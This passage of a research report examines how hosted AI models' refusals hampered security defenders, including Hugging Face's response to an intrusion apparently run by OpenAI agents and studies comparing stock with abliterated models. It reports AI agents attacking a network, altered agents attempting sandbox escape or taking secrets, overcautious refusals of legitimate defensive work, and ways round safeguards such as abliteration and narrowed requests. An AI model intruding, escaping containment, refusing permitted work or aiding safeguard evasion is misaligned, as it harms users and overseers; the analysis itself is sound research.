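Talos writes that the switch delayed Hugging Face's response, and Kumari writes in *Decoded*, an explainer for the Indian newspaper *Business Standard*, that guardrails slowed the forensic analysis, but neither says by how much. Hugging Face's figures of hours and days compare AI-assisted with ordinary forensic work, so they don't show how much time passed between the first blocked request and the first useful answer from GLM-5.2.

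The dates roughly limit how much time the security team could have lost to the refusals. Noze's daily counts add up to 16,483 actions by the end of July 12, so a log of more than 17,000 events must include part of July 13, when the team cut off the intruder's network access. Hugging Face described the results on July 16. If the team started once the log was complete, the refusals, the setup of GLM-5.2 and the analysis all took place within about three days. If it started earlier on a partial log, it could have lost more time.

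It is also unclear whether any urgent work depended on the analysis. EconoTimes' *Chinese Reports Link Hugging Face Breach to AI-Agent Security Risks* (2026) says the team used GLM-5.2 after containing the intrusion, whereas Lee describes a switch in the middle of the response. Both could be partly right. A team can cut off an intruder without fully reconstructing the attack, but it needs a list of the credentials the intruder touched to know which to revoke. Hugging Face had revoked the stolen credentials by July 20 at the latest. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI called that day to ask for help revoking them and learned that this was already done.

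A better-documented delay came from Hugging Face's handling of alerts, not from refusals. According to noze, several of the company's monitoring layers picked up signs of the attack while it was running, but the system failed to raise the alerts' priority, and nobody connected them in time. That failure gave the intruder more time inside the network. The company's repairs included making sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day. The refusals may have delayed understanding of the attack by hours or days, but nobody has shown that they prolonged the break-in or increased the damage.

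### The asymmetry argument

Hugging Face drew a wider lesson under the heading "The asymmetry problem", and many commentators took it up. The full argument has four steps:

1. Attackers can use capable models without obeying any usage policy.
2. The hosted models that defenders rely on block legitimate defensive work.
3. Defenders cannot easily make up for this with other models.
4. The harm to defence is greater than whatever the safeguards deny to attackers.

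Some attackers almost certainly have unrestricted models. Talos notes that they can download GLM-5.2 or Kimi K3, another Chinese open-weight model, and abliterate it if its remaining refusals get in the way. Delangue told Forlini that attackers already use agents and "obviously don't respect any guardrails". The intrusion at his own company is a poor example, because the agents ran on closed models whose developer had deliberately reduced their refusals. Hugging Face had supposed in its disclosure that the attacker had either jailbroken a hosted model or used an unrestricted open-weight one. OpenAI claims in its later technical report that its production guardrails would have detected the activity as unsafe. If that is right, a lack of safeguards contributed to the attack, even though safeguards also obstructed the investigation.

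The claim that hosted models block defensive work has the best support. The evidence is this case and the refusal rates in the competition study and Anthropic's own tests, though those rates vary greatly between models and tasks.

Whether defenders can compensate is more doubtful. Hugging Face did so with a model that anyone can download. Talos fairly replies that most organizations could not have switched at short notice, but an attacker needs the same chips as a defender to run GLM-5.2 and can rent them from the same sort of company. The attacker's main advantage is probably time. Attackers can find a suitable model before they begin, while defenders may not discover that their model refuses until an intruder is already in the network. Defenders also have to follow procurement rules and keep promises to clients. Preparation would remove some of these serious handicaps without any change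 to the hosted models.

The last step depends on how much better the closed models are. Lukasz Olejnik, a technology consultant and visiting fellow at King's College London, told CNA that restricting legitimate defenders while attackers keep capable models "creates an asymmetric disadvantage", and that the gap will widen as open models improve. Talos argues that frontier models were recently far enough ahead to justify the friction, but that open-weight models have since closed most of the gap in reasoning. If this is also true of attack skills, safeguards on hosted models deny attackers little. If the closed models still have a large lead, loosening their safeguards for everyone would give attackers capabilities they can't get elsewhere, and the intrusion by OpenAI's models was an example of what that might look like. In *OpenAI’s disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the cognitive scientist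 Gary Marcus considers both how open models helped the defenders and how attackers could use them, and finds the net effect "hard to assess". The Hugging Face case can't settle this, because it includes no comparison of how much each kind of model would have helped an attacker.

People who accept the argument also disagree about the remedy. Delangue wrote on X that all defenders need "more powerful models without restrictions, especially open ones", which goes well beyond his company's disclosure. David Sacks, the Trump administration's former AI adviser, saw no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without trouble. Shrenik Kothari, an analyst at the investment bank Robert W. Baird, agreed that the guardrails were creating an opening for competitors but told CNA that "the answer is not simply to remove them". He wants developers to replace the single refusal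 layer for everyone with "controlled capability allocation", in which a model's permitted tasks depend on who is using it.

Kothari's reply fits the facts of this case better than Sacks's does. The responders had difficulty because the guardrails couldn't verify their identities, and a provider can address that by checking identities in advance. But these checks help only if the defender has completed them before the incident, and they don't help a team that can't send its logs to an outside company.

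### Preparing a model before an incident

Hugging Face advised having a capable model that runs on one's own infrastructure "vetted and ready before an incident", both to avoid being locked out by guardrails and to keep attack data and credentials in-house. Lee gives heads of security the same advice and adds that their fallback should be a tested model, not an exception process. Noze recommends that the incident response plan name the model to use when the usual one refuses.

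A sensible test would be to run the model on the log of a past incident that the team already understands. This would show what the model refuses to analyze, which events it misinterprets and how long it takes on the available hardware. Hugging Face published no such results for GLM-5.2, so other organizations can't assume that the model will work as well on their logs, or that a smaller model would be adequate.

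Talos suggests that teams first measure how often their current model refuses, which would also show whether they need a fallback. For those that do, it describes a gateway that uses a frontier model for most daily work, detects refusals and sends the refused requests to a smaller model under the organization's control. This costs less than hosting everything, but the team has to maintain both systems and make sure they interpret requests the same way. An automatic gateway would also make displacement routine, because refused requests would go to the smaller model without an analyst deciding to switch.

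## Code reviewers and vulnerability researchers who switched

Few security teams will ever have to reconstruct an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but many routinely check their own code for vulnerabilities. One such check, a review of a project called OpenWorker, is the closest match so far to a frontier coding agent refusing a task and an open-weight model finishing it in an open scaffold. In *Open Models, Open Harnesses, Open Security* (2026), the computer scientist Andrew Ng calls it his team's "own version of Hugging Face's experience".

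### Andrew Ng's review of OpenWorker

Ng, who co-founded the online-course company Coursera, and Rohit Prsad released OpenWorker, an open-source agent that delivers finished work, such as a polished document or an updated calendar entry. The team regularly asks agents to look for security problems in the project's code. Neither Claude Code running Fable 5 nor Codex running GPT-5.6 Sol finished one such review.

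Codex followed well-known procedures to map out possible ways to attack the program, then refused to go further. Claude Code proposed continuing on a less capable model. That matches Fable 5's fallback routing to Opus 4.8, so a classifier probably flagged the request. Ng illustrates his letter with a picture of the safeguards flagging it. He doesn't quote Codex's reply, so it's unclear whether GPT-5.6 Sol itself declined or a separate check stopped it.

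The team then ran GLM-5.2 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 in OpenWorker itself. Ng doesn't mention modifying either model, so both were apparently stock. He writes that the models let the team "make progress and gain confidence" in the system's security, and elsewhere that they completed the review. His letter includes no findings and no comparison with what Codex had already mapped. A review that finds little will raise a team's confidence whether the code is sound or the model missed the bugs. The letter is therefore good evidence that the open-weight models accepted the work, but weak evidence that they did it well.

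Confidentiality can't explain this switch, because OpenWorker's code is already public. The team had started with the closed agents and Ng doesn't mention cost, so without the refusals it would probably have finished the review with those agents. But an open-weight model may not have been its only choice. The team could have accepted the weaker Claude model, narrowed the request or tried another closed model, and Ng doesn't say whether it did any of these. Anthropic says its newer Opus 5 can still scan source code, so a similar review might now work on a closed model.

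Ng has an interest in the story, having announced OpenWorker only the week before. He uses the episode to argue that secure software needs open agent software as well as open-weight models, and he urges supporters of open-weight models to keep up the pressure in Washington. His interest doesn't make the refusals doubtful, since they fit what both companies say about their safeguards. The refusals explain why the team changed models, but they may not explain its choice of scaffold, because the makers of a new agent would have had reasons to try it on its own code anyway.

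### An engineer blocked on his own product

A second account describes the same sequence and doesn't promote a product. In techtipsy's *Fuck your AI safeguards* (November 2026), a senior product engineer describes asking Claude Code for easy security improvements to a project he was working on. Claude Code found a simple oversight that needed a one-line fix. He agreed to the fix, and then the safeguards stopped the agent.

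He writes that he made the service more secure with open-weight models hosted in the European Union, "such as GLM 5.3". He says he used them to show that the flaw was real, help fix it and check that the fix worked. Providers often block the first of these steps, proof of trigger. The model he names is a stock one, and he mentions abliterated models only as something criminals use. He doesn't name the scaffold or describe the flaw, so nobody else can judge how hard the task was or why a classifier might have flagged it.

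This case probably passes the third test too, because he was already using Claude Code on the same code when it stopped. He objects to the data retention that Anthropic's vetted programme requires on confidentiality grounds, which helps explain why he didn't apply for access but not why he left Claude Code. His claim that open-weight models were the "only way" to secure the service goes too far. An experienced engineer could have made a one-line fix by hand, though proving the flaw might have taken longer.

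techtipsy had met such blocks before. When someone publishes an exploit for software that his service uses, he wants to know whether an attacker could adapt it to his own setup. Claude, he says, sends him to an older model that still resists helping. This need comes back with each new exploit, so his displacement may be more than a single event, although he doesn't say that he has stopped using Claude Code for other work.

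### The researchers TechCrunch interviewed

In July 2026 the news site TechCrunch interviewed several security researchers about these restrictions. The French site Begeek summarized the interviews and claimed that researchers are leaving over-restricted American models for open alternatives, some of them Chinese. The individual accounts support this claim less strongly than Begeek's summary suggests.

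Chris Thompson, who runs RemoteThreat and founded the conference Offensive AI Con, says models answer inconsistently and their limits change almost daily, even inside the programmes that are supposed to relax them. Researchers lose time trying to get the model to help instead of analyzing flaws. He says this pushes serious researchers towards downloadable models such as GLM, which they run locally without anyone's approval. Begeek doesn't report that Thompson himself has switched, name anyone who has, or say whether those who switched use stock or altered versions.

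The inconsistency he complains about is a problem that refusal rates don't measure. A model that predictably refuses one request in ten is easier to plan around than one that accepts a request one day and blocks it the next. A researcher might reasonably leave the second model even if it refuses less often overall.

Two security experts criticized the restrictions, but neither is reported to have switched models. Chris Anley, chief scientist at the security consultancy NCC Group, defended exploiting a bug to prove that it is real, but conceded that the same prompts can help an attacker. Mark Dowd, a well-known vulnerability researcher, objected to large private companies deciding on their own what is acceptable in security.

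An unnamed researcher at a maker of smartphone components said that, outside Anthropic's vetted programme, the tools become almost useless once they detect security-related activity, but did not report switching to another model. Giuseppe Cali uses AI to understand code and build supporting tools. He finds bugs and turns them into exploits himself, so a model that refused those tasks would affect him little.

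Paolo Stagno is chief technology officer of Crowdfense, a company that buys previously unknown exploits. He uses local models and prefers them for finding vulnerabilities and writing exploits, because he doesn't want a sensitive flaw to leak through a cloud service or end up in a future model's training data. Refusals have little to do with his choice. He finds the vetted programmes infantilizing, but his team still uses frontier models for reverse engineering.

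So in Begeek's summary, none of the six people describes personally moving to an open-weight model because a closed one refused.

### Confidentiality without a refusal

Stagno switched because he worried about leaks, and he would still worry if Anthropic and OpenAI dropped all their cyber restrictions. Refusals would decide which model he used only if the companies could guarantee that nothing left his control.

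The consultancy SRLabs faces the same problem on behalf of its clients. In *Beyond Fable*, Karsten Nohl writes that many organizations that commission security tests don't want their source code shared with cloud services, particularly in finance, government and critical infrastructure. He doesn't think a contract with the provider can remove the risk entirely. For these clients, a closed model was never an option for reading the code, even one that wouldn't refuse the work.

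SRLabs still recommends closed models for part of the work. A cloud model plans the review from a list of the project's files, its database structure and similar metadata. A small open-weight model, apparently unmodified, then reads the code on a laptop and looks for vulnerabilities, and the cloud model combines the results into a report. Nohl found the local model competitive enough to be useful for the middle step.

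Fable 5 did the planning and reporting without refusing, and Nohl watched for a handoff to Opus 4.8 but saw none. The model flagged Ng's request for a security scan but organized this one, probably because it never had to read the code or exploit anything. Nohl observes that it does decline exploitation requests. A team that divides its work this way for confidentiality may therefore avoid many refusals without intending to.

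SRLabs and Stagno are also protecting different things. SRLabs keeps the code on the machine but sends the findings to the cloud so the model can write them up. That would be unacceptable to Stagno, since the finding is what he wants to keep secret. Nohl openly acknowledges the limits of the promise, saying that "no source leaves the building" is accurate but "nothing leaves" is not.

Moving to an open-weight model doesn't by itself keep data in-house. techtipsy sent his code to a European host, which presumably could have read it. The move did let him choose which company received his code and in which jurisdiction.

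### Cost, capability and willingness

Price can lead security companies to use open-weight models in much the same way refusals do. Anderson (2026), in *My Anthropic Bill Made Me Do It*, explains why his security company, DefectDojo, gives well-defined coding work to stock Kimi K3, which costs 30% as much per token as Fable 5 at list prices. The company runs it on servers in the United States, using a version of Moonshot's coding agent that it modified to be stricter. It still uses Fable 5 for planning, adversarial review and "anything investigative". Anderson mentions no refusals, but if he had described one blocked request and left out the bill, DefectDojo would look like another customer driven away by refusals.

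People whose requests are refused can switch only if another model is capable enough. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported in June that the data-analysis company Graphistry considered GLM-5.2 the first open-weight model it had tested that it would recommend for a "frontier-like" cybersecurity experience. A year earlier, someone in Ng's position might have had to accept the weaker Claude model or do the work by hand. Others run both closed and open-weight models to show that the workflow matters more than the choice of model. In APNIC's *Finding zero days with any model* (2026), Niels Provos reports finding previously unknown vulnerabilities with Opus 4.6, Sonnet 4.6 and GLM 5.1, using a scaffold he designed.

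On a CyberScoop podcast, David Slater of the security company Armadin credited GLM-5.2 with "willingness", meaning a readiness to do offensive security work without the safeguards of the leading Western developers. Someone who compares models for willingness before starting a project may never meet a refusal on it. Their case would then fail the first of the three tests, even though other people's refusals influenced the choice. The tests are deliberately strict and will exclude anyone who switched because they expected refusals.

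### Two practitioners who stayed

Some people keep using a model despite constant refusals. O'Connor (2026), in *SANS Threat Analysis Rundown in Review*, describes the weeks he and the threat researcher Thomas Roccia spent using Fable 5. Anything even slightly related to security sent them back to Opus 4.8, as did some unrelated questions.

Roccia responded by narrowing his requests. When he asked Fable 5 to review all of a tool that scans dark web sites, the request triggered the safeguards at once. When he asked only about the part that runs several scans in parallel, Fable 5 would often help. This is useful for making the tool faster, but a security review also has to cover the sensitive parts and how they fit together, which still takes a person or another model.

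O'Connor also urges caution about moving such work to Chinese open-weight models, because they have their own guardrails, which follow the Chinese government's sensitivities. An attacker could plant text in malware to trigger them and break the defender's analysis, though O'Connor doesn't report a case of this. A defender who switches to a stock model to escape one set of refusals may therefore face another.

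The accounts compare as follows on the three tests.

| Account | Main motive | Specific refusal? | Open-weight model did the task? | Would have stayed without the refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ng | Refusal | Yes, from two agents | Yes, by his account; stock Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 | Probably |
| techtipsy | Refusal | Yes | Yes, by his account; stock GLM 5.3 named | Probably |
| Thompson, in Begeek | Unpredictable limits | General complaint | Unnamed colleagues use GLM | Not shown |
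| Stagno, in Begeek | Confidentiality | None described | Local models, not named | No |
| Nohl | Confidentiality | None in planning or reporting | Yes, for reading code; stock models | No |
| Anderson | Cost | None mentioned | Yes, for routine coding; stock Kimi K3 | No refusal to remove |
| O'Connor and Roccia | None; they stayed | Yes, repeatedly | No switch reported | They stayed despite it |

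### Surveys count adoption, not switching

No survey found for this report measures how many practitioners switch models after a refusal, but several measure how many use AI. Bugcrowd, which connects organizations with freelance hackers, surveyed more than 2,000 hackers. In 2025, 82% said they used generative AI in their work, up from 64% in 2023, according to MSSP Alert's *Ethical hackers are ramping up AI adoption, collaboration*. SANS (2026) surveyed 536 practitioners and found that 61% use AI in red-team work. Pentest-Tools.com's *AI pentesting in 2026* (2026) covers 158 practitioners who all use AI tools to assess vulnerabilities, only 20.3% of whom have a workflow for sorting large volumes of AI-generated findings. Rising adoption probably means that more people encounter refusals, but these surveys don't measure what people do after a refusal.

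Usage data have a similar gap. *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent shows cost of US guardrails*, a July 2026 Reuters article by Soni and Singh, reported that GLM-5.2 had climbed rapidly on the usage charts of OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models. These charts combine traffic for every purpose and leave out models that people run on their own hardware. GLM-5.2 was also cheap and came out in June, the month of Fable 5's suspension, so its rise may have had causes other than refusals of security requests.

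That leaves published accounts, which may overstate how common switching is because rewording a question gives people less to write about. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that 1,000 practitioners meet a refusal in one month, and that 30 of them finish the task on an open-weight model while the rest rephrase, wait or do it by hand. If one in ten of the switchers writes about it, but only one in 500 of the others does, readers will see three accounts of switching and about two of staying. Switching will look like the usual response, although only 3% of people did it. People with an open product or a policy argument have a further reason to write.

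Some cases may also go unreported, because consultants often can't discuss client work and an employee may not want to admit using a Chinese model, let alone an abliterated one. This could partly explain why the detailed accounts all involve stock models. The published cases therefore show that displacement happens and set a minimum for how often, but their share of the public discussion doesn't indicate what share of practitioners have switched. They also aren't fully independent, since Ng had Hugging Face's example in mind when he told his own story.

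A survey could do better by also asking people who had a request refused in the past month how they finished that task, whether any open-weight model they used was stock or modified, and which model they opened for the next task. Organizations that follow Cisco Talos' advice to monitor refusals could answer from their logs rather than from memory.

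## Does an uncensored model make a better security agent? The paired experiment

The practitioners who have described a switch in detail all used stock open-weight models, and an uncensored model would not necessarily have served them better. In May 2026, David and Gervais of University College London ran four stock models as security agents, along with a version of each altered to remove refusals. Two of the altered models solved more tasks than their originals and two solved fewer. In the main comparison, the stock model never visibly refused anything, so fewer refusals can't explain why its altered version did better.

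### The tasks and the scoring

The benchmark has 30 small tasks built around code with known defects, six in each of five classes:

- Vulnerability localization: find the file, function and root cause of a flaw.
- Reachability validation: work out whether a local service can actually reach the flawed code.
- Proof of trigger: show inside the sandbox that something can set off the flaw.
- Patch verification: confirm that a fixed version blocks the same trigger.
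- Report writing: explain the impact, evidence and remedy without giving reusable exploit details.

A program decides whether a run succeeded by checking files, command output, running services and the final report against conditions the researchers set in advance. An agent therefore can't pass just by claiming to have finished.

Each run also gets a grounding score out of five, which measures how well the agent tied its conclusions to the code. The agent earns one point for reading the expected file and one for each of four items named in its report: the expected file, the expected function or other symbol, the type of issue, and a piece of local evidence. The scoring program only searches for expected words, so it can't tell whether the reasoning is sound, and an agent can score five and still fail the task.

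The four stock models were the 31-billion and 26-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 4, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. Outside developers had made the altered versions. The Gemma ones were uncensored models, and the Qwen and Llama ones were abliterated. All eight models ran in the same scaffold with the same tools and budgets.

Every model attempted each task five times, using a different random seed, a number that determines the random part of its word choices, for each attempt. That makes 150 runs per model and 1,200 in total. Another 300 runs tested the stock Gemma 31B with two other prompts, bringing the security runs to 1,500. The researchers added 800 control runs on ordinary coding tasks.

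| Model | Successes in 150 runs, stock | Successes in 150 runs, altered | Unsafe runs, altered | Grounding, stock | Grounding, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 1 (0.7%) | 21 (14.0%) | 0 (0.0%) | 3.27 | 3.91 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0 (0.0%) | 16 (10.7%) | 8 (5.3%) | 1.64 | 4.12 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 8 (5.3%) | 3 (2.0%) | 0 (0.0%) | 3.17 | 3.21 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 (3.3%) | 0 (0.0%) | 5 (3.3%) | 2.80 | 0.21 |

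The best of these agents, the altered Gemma 31B, failed 86% of the time. No model in any pair completed a proof-of-trigger or patch-verification task, so all 21 of the altered Gemma's successes came from the 90 runs in the other three classes, where it succeeded 23% of the time.

### How strong is the Gemma result?

David and Gervais compared the two versions of Gemma 31B by pairing each stock run with the altered run that had the same task and seed. Both versions failed in 128 of the 150 pairs, so those pairs don't show which is better. In the remaining 22, the altered model alone succeeded in 21 and the stock model alone succeeded in one.

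McNemar's test asks how surprising that split would be if the two models were equally good, in which case each of the 22 pairs would be a fair coin toss. Of the 2^22 possible sequences of tosses, one gives the stock model no wins and 22 give it exactly one. Doubling the total, to allow for an equally lopsided result in the other direction, gives

p = 2 × (1 + 22) / 2^22 ≈ 0.000011.

The calculation assumes 22 independent tosses, but they aren't independent. Five runs of one task share the same files, bug and instructions, so a model that solves the task once will probably solve it again with another seed. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024), a guide to statistics for model evaluations, explains that when results within a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as a single observation. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing models, makes the same point about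 repeated samples of one question.

In the coding controls, the altered Gemma 31B succeeded in 15 of 40 runs on eight short repair tasks, and the stock model succeeded in none. If every run counted separately, McNemar's test would give p of about 0.00006 (2/2^15). David and Gervais also ran a test that treats each task as one unit. It calculates how often a gap this large would appear if a coin toss decided, for each task, which model got which results. That test gives p = 0.25, the value for three tasks won by the altered model and five ties (2/2^3). All 15 successes must therefore have come from three tasks, each solved with every seed. The extra seeds show that the altered model solves those three reliably, but they add no evidence about other tasks.

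On the security tasks, the same test gives p = 0.024 for Gemma 31B and p = 0.032 for Gemma 26B. Both gaps are still unlikely to be due to chance, but the evidence is far weaker than a p-value of 0.000011 would indicate. The value for Gemma 26B is close to 2/2^6, which implies that all 16 of its altered version's successes came from about six tasks.

The two losses are less certain than the Gemma gains. Qwen's drop from eight successes to three has a p-value of 0.18 even when every run counts separately. On the same basis, Llama's drop from five to none has a p-value of 0.06.

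### Refusals don't explain the gap

The 31B runs contain no refusals, partial or complete, and no cases where the model held back an action the task needed. Two language models reviewed a sample of 120 Gemma runs without knowing which model had produced each one, and they agreed on every refusal judgement.

Changing the prompt didn't help either. When the researchers told the stock Gemma 31B that the work was local, authorized and defensive, it succeeded in none of 150 runs. A jailbreak-style prompt, meant to reduce refusals, produced one success, as did the ordinary prompt. These results make sense if the model wasn't refusing the work.

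The two versions differed in the precision of their reports. In one task, both read the file containing a path traversal flaw, which lets a user reach files outside the intended folder. The stock model wrote a plausible report but named the wrong function, `read_user_file`. The altered model correctly named `open_user_file` and pointed to the line of code that joined the paths unsafely. Across all the security tasks, the altered model named the expected symbol in 81% of runs and the stock model in 41%.

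Safety training may still have made the stock model vaguer about security flaws without making it refuse. The controls were designed to detect this, because a model that is vague only about security should perform normally on ordinary code.

| Model | 12 basic coding tasks, stock | 12 basic coding tasks, altered | 8 repair tasks, stock | 8 repair tasks, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.0% | 40.0% | 0.0% | 37.5% |
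| Gemma 4 26B | 0.0% | 51.7% | 0.0% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The altered Gemma models did even better on ordinary bugs, such as parsing errors and mistaken conditions, than on security. David and Gervais had set four conditions for claiming that safety training specifically impairs security work:

1. The altered model succeeds more often.
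2. The stock model refuses more, or leaves out more of the security content.
3. The stock model's losses come at the steps that are particular to security, rather than in general planning or tool use.
4. Ordinary coding shows no comparable gap.

The Gemma results don't meet the last condition, so the researchers reject a security-specific effect. They attribute the gap to a broader difference in capability and grounding under their scaffold.

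Even that may overstate the alteration's effect. The stock Gemma 31B failed all 100 of its coding runs, although Google promotes the model for coding and agent work, so the setup probably suited it badly. In a trial on ten of the security tasks with a strict scaffold, the stock model mishandled the required response format in all 50 runs, while the altered model did so in one. Removing refusals shouldn't teach a model to follow a format. The main experiment's more forgiving scaffold eliminated those failures, but the stock model still solved none of the ten tasks, so the format can't be the whole explanation.

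The size of the gain is also suspicious. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) measured 42 altered models, including Gemma 4 models, and found average capability changes ranging from a loss of 4.2 percentage points to a gain of 0.9. Its tests differ from these agent tasks, but a gain of 40 points on basic coding is far outside that range. A difference between the two Gemma files, or in how the scaffold handled them, seems a more likely cause than the removal of refusals.

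Longer answers may have inflated the grounding scores. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026), a draft paper, tested stock and abliterated versions of Gemma and Qwen on predicting whether Polish shares would rise or fall, a task that gives a model little reason to refuse. The abliterated models predicted rises more often, by 12.2 percentage points for Gemma and 7.4 for Qwen, and gave longer justifications. If the altered Gemma agents also wrote more, their answers would have been more likely to contain the words the scoring program searched for. The draft also found that abliteration made Gemma less confident and Qwen more so, so one altered model is a poor guide to how another will behave.

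### Broken tool use

The abliterated Llama hardly worked as an agent. David and Gervais classed 124 of its 150 security runs as tool failures, compared with 35 for the stock model. Its grounding score of 0.21 means it didn't earn the point for reading the right file in most runs. It did equally badly on the coding controls, so the problem wasn't specific to security.

The failure categories are approximate. In the audit of Gemma runs, the two reviewers agreed with the original label in 37% and 47% of cases. But imprecise labelling can't explain a gap as wide as 124 to 35, especially since the grounding score, which doesn't depend on the labels, also fell sharply.

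Removing refusals doesn't always cause this damage, even in the same model. *Applying Refusal-Vector Ablation to Llama 3.1 70B Agents* (2024) removed refusals from Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and found only a small, statistically insignificant drop on harmless tool-using tasks. Someone else had made the version that failed in the London experiment, and a fault in that file or a poor fit with the scaffold could have caused the collapse. Two abliterated copies of one model can evidently differ a great deal, and a user can't tell from the download page whether a copy is damaged. Running a few ordinary coding tasks in the intended scaffold would have revealed the problem.

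### Unsafe actions

David and Gervais counted a run as unsafe if the agent tried to escape the sandbox, contacted outside systems, took secrets beyond the scope of the task, or wrote reusable attack instructions that broke the containment rules. Eight of the altered Gemma 26B's 150 runs (5.3%) were unsafe, compared with none of the stock version's. Five of the altered Llama's runs (3.3%) were unsafe, but David and Gervais give no matching figure for the stock Llama, so the alteration might not have caused those five.

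It also doesn't report how many of the unsafe runs fell under each part of the definition, which makes the rates hard to interpret. An attempt to leave the sandbox would worry anyone running an agent on a work computer, but a penetration tester with permission might have wanted the agent to write a reusable exploit.

The Gemma comparison has another possible explanation. The stock 26B model solved nothing and had a grounding score of only 1.64, so it may have had fewer opportunities to overstep than a model that got further with its tasks. But the altered Llama model produced five unsafe runs without completing a single task, so a model can act unsafely without being competent.

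The altered Gemma 31B and Qwen had no unsafe runs, so removing refusals doesn't reliably lead to unsafe behaviour in a sandbox with the network off. The other two altered models did have unsafe runs under those conditions. A practitioner's own machine may have fewer restrictions, and unsafe behaviour there could do more harm.

### What the experiment can't tell a practitioner

The people in the documented cases often wanted proof that a flaw was real or that a fix had worked. No agent in the experiment solved either kind of task. In one proof-of-trigger run, the altered Gemma 31B named the right file and function and described the evidence, but never supplied the executable check the task required. Because every model scored zero on these tasks, the experiment can't show whether an altered model is better at the work hosted services are most likely to block.

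The models are also small, with at most 31 billion parameters, while the GLM-5.2 model that Hugging Face used has 744 billion. Larger models make fewer elementary mistakes with tools, so refusals could account for a bigger share of their failures. If the stock version accepts the work, refusals would account for none.

The experiment compared Gemma with an altered Gemma and included no frontier coding agent. It therefore doesn't show whether a practitioner whose request Claude Code has just refused would do better with a local model than with a partial answer from Claude, a narrower request or an hour of manual work. It does show that a stock model, run without a provider's classifier, accepted the security tasks in this benchmark, which is consistent with the accounts from Hugging Face and Andrew Ng.

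David and Gervais acknowledge the pairs are imperfect and describe the altered models as probes, not recommendations. A cleaner experiment would start with one model file, remove only the refusals from a copy, and compress both versions the same way before testing.

### When removing refusals does help

In *Willing but Unable*, Carleo, Liguori and colleagues (2026) came closer to that design, using a task that some stock models did refuse. They asked Qwen2.5-Coder in three sizes to rewrite safe Python code so that it contained an SQL injection flaw, a common bug that lets a user's input change a database query. They wanted labelled examples for training vulnerability detectors. They made the abliterated versions themselves and compressed them to the same 4-bit format as the originals.

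| Model and type of code | Stock refused | Stock inserted the flaw | Abliterated inserted the flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14B, web applications | 100% | 0% | 88% |
| 14B, short snippets | 100% | 0% | 97% |
| 7B, web applications | 73% | 22% | 90% |
| 7B, short snippets | 5% | 94% | 89% |
| 3B, web applications | 0% | 32% | 25% |
| 3B, short snippets | 7% | 50% | 48% |

Abliteration greatly improved results where the stock model had been refusing, but barely changed them elsewhere. On web applications, the 7B model's success rate rose from 22% to 90%. The stock version had already succeeded about 81% of the time when it attempted the task, so the gain came mostly from an ability the model already had. Abliteration did nothing for the 3B model, which rarely refused and often failed, because, as Carleo and colleagues say, removing refusals doesn't create a missing capability.

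The 7B model is the same stock model whose abliterated version showed no gain in the London experiment. Here the task openly asked it to insert a vulnerability, whereas the agent tasks asked it to find, check or explain one. This was a small study of one bug type, with 70 code samples and no agent. Inserting flaws is further from everyday defence than reviewing code.

OpenAI found a similar contrast within a single model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained the company's open-weight gpt-oss-120b not to refuse. The stock model refused one biology test outright and scored zero, and training that included this step raised the score above the human-expert baseline. The stock model never refused the hacking challenges, and anti-refusal training brought no meaningful benefit on them. Most failures there were general, such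 as wasting time on slow commands or giving up on a promising approach too early. OpenAI used the study to support its decision to release the model, but the finding on refusals fits the other evidence.

Agents may also refuse less than chat tests suggest. In the 2024 Llama experiment, the stock 70B model refused all 28 harmful requests in a chat, but with tools it refused only seven and completed 18. *PentestEval* (2025), a penetration-testing benchmark, recorded six refusals in 648 attempts to write or revise exploits, a rate of 0.93%. The models it tested, which included Claude 3.7 and GPT-4o, failed mostly because their attempts were wrong. These models are older, and newer hosted services block much more exploit work, so the rate doesn't apply to Claude Code today.

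A low refusal rate shows only that a model will attempt the work. Before looking for an uncensored version, a defender can run the stock model on the task and read its output. If the model refuses, removing the refusals may help, but it risks the side effects seen in Llama and Gemma. If the model tries and gets the answer wrong, a more capable model or a better scaffold will probably help more.

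## How well open-weight models do security work

David and Gervais did not test any frontier coding agents, so their results don't measure how much capability someone loses by leaving Claude Code or Codex. In other tests, the best open-weight models come close to recent closed models on short, well-defined security tasks but fall well behind on long attacks and difficult exploits. As far as the published accounts show, all the open-weight models in these tests were unmodified.

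### AISI's comparison of open and closed models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published the most systematic comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It covers two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Each tried 70 short tasks in areas such as exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering and cryptography. The easiest 18 suit someone with a technical background but little security experience, while the hardest eight usually take an expert with over ten years' practice. The models had five attempts at each task, of up to 2.5 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) each.

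AISI matched each open-weight model with a closed model that performed about as well, then counted the months between their releases. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed like Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's earlier internal tests, open-weight models from 2025 had trailed closed models by six to ten months.

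The gap was wider on long attacks. AISI's simulated company network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, finishing about level with Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not among the leading cyber models. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. A stalled run also doesn't show whether the model lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan.

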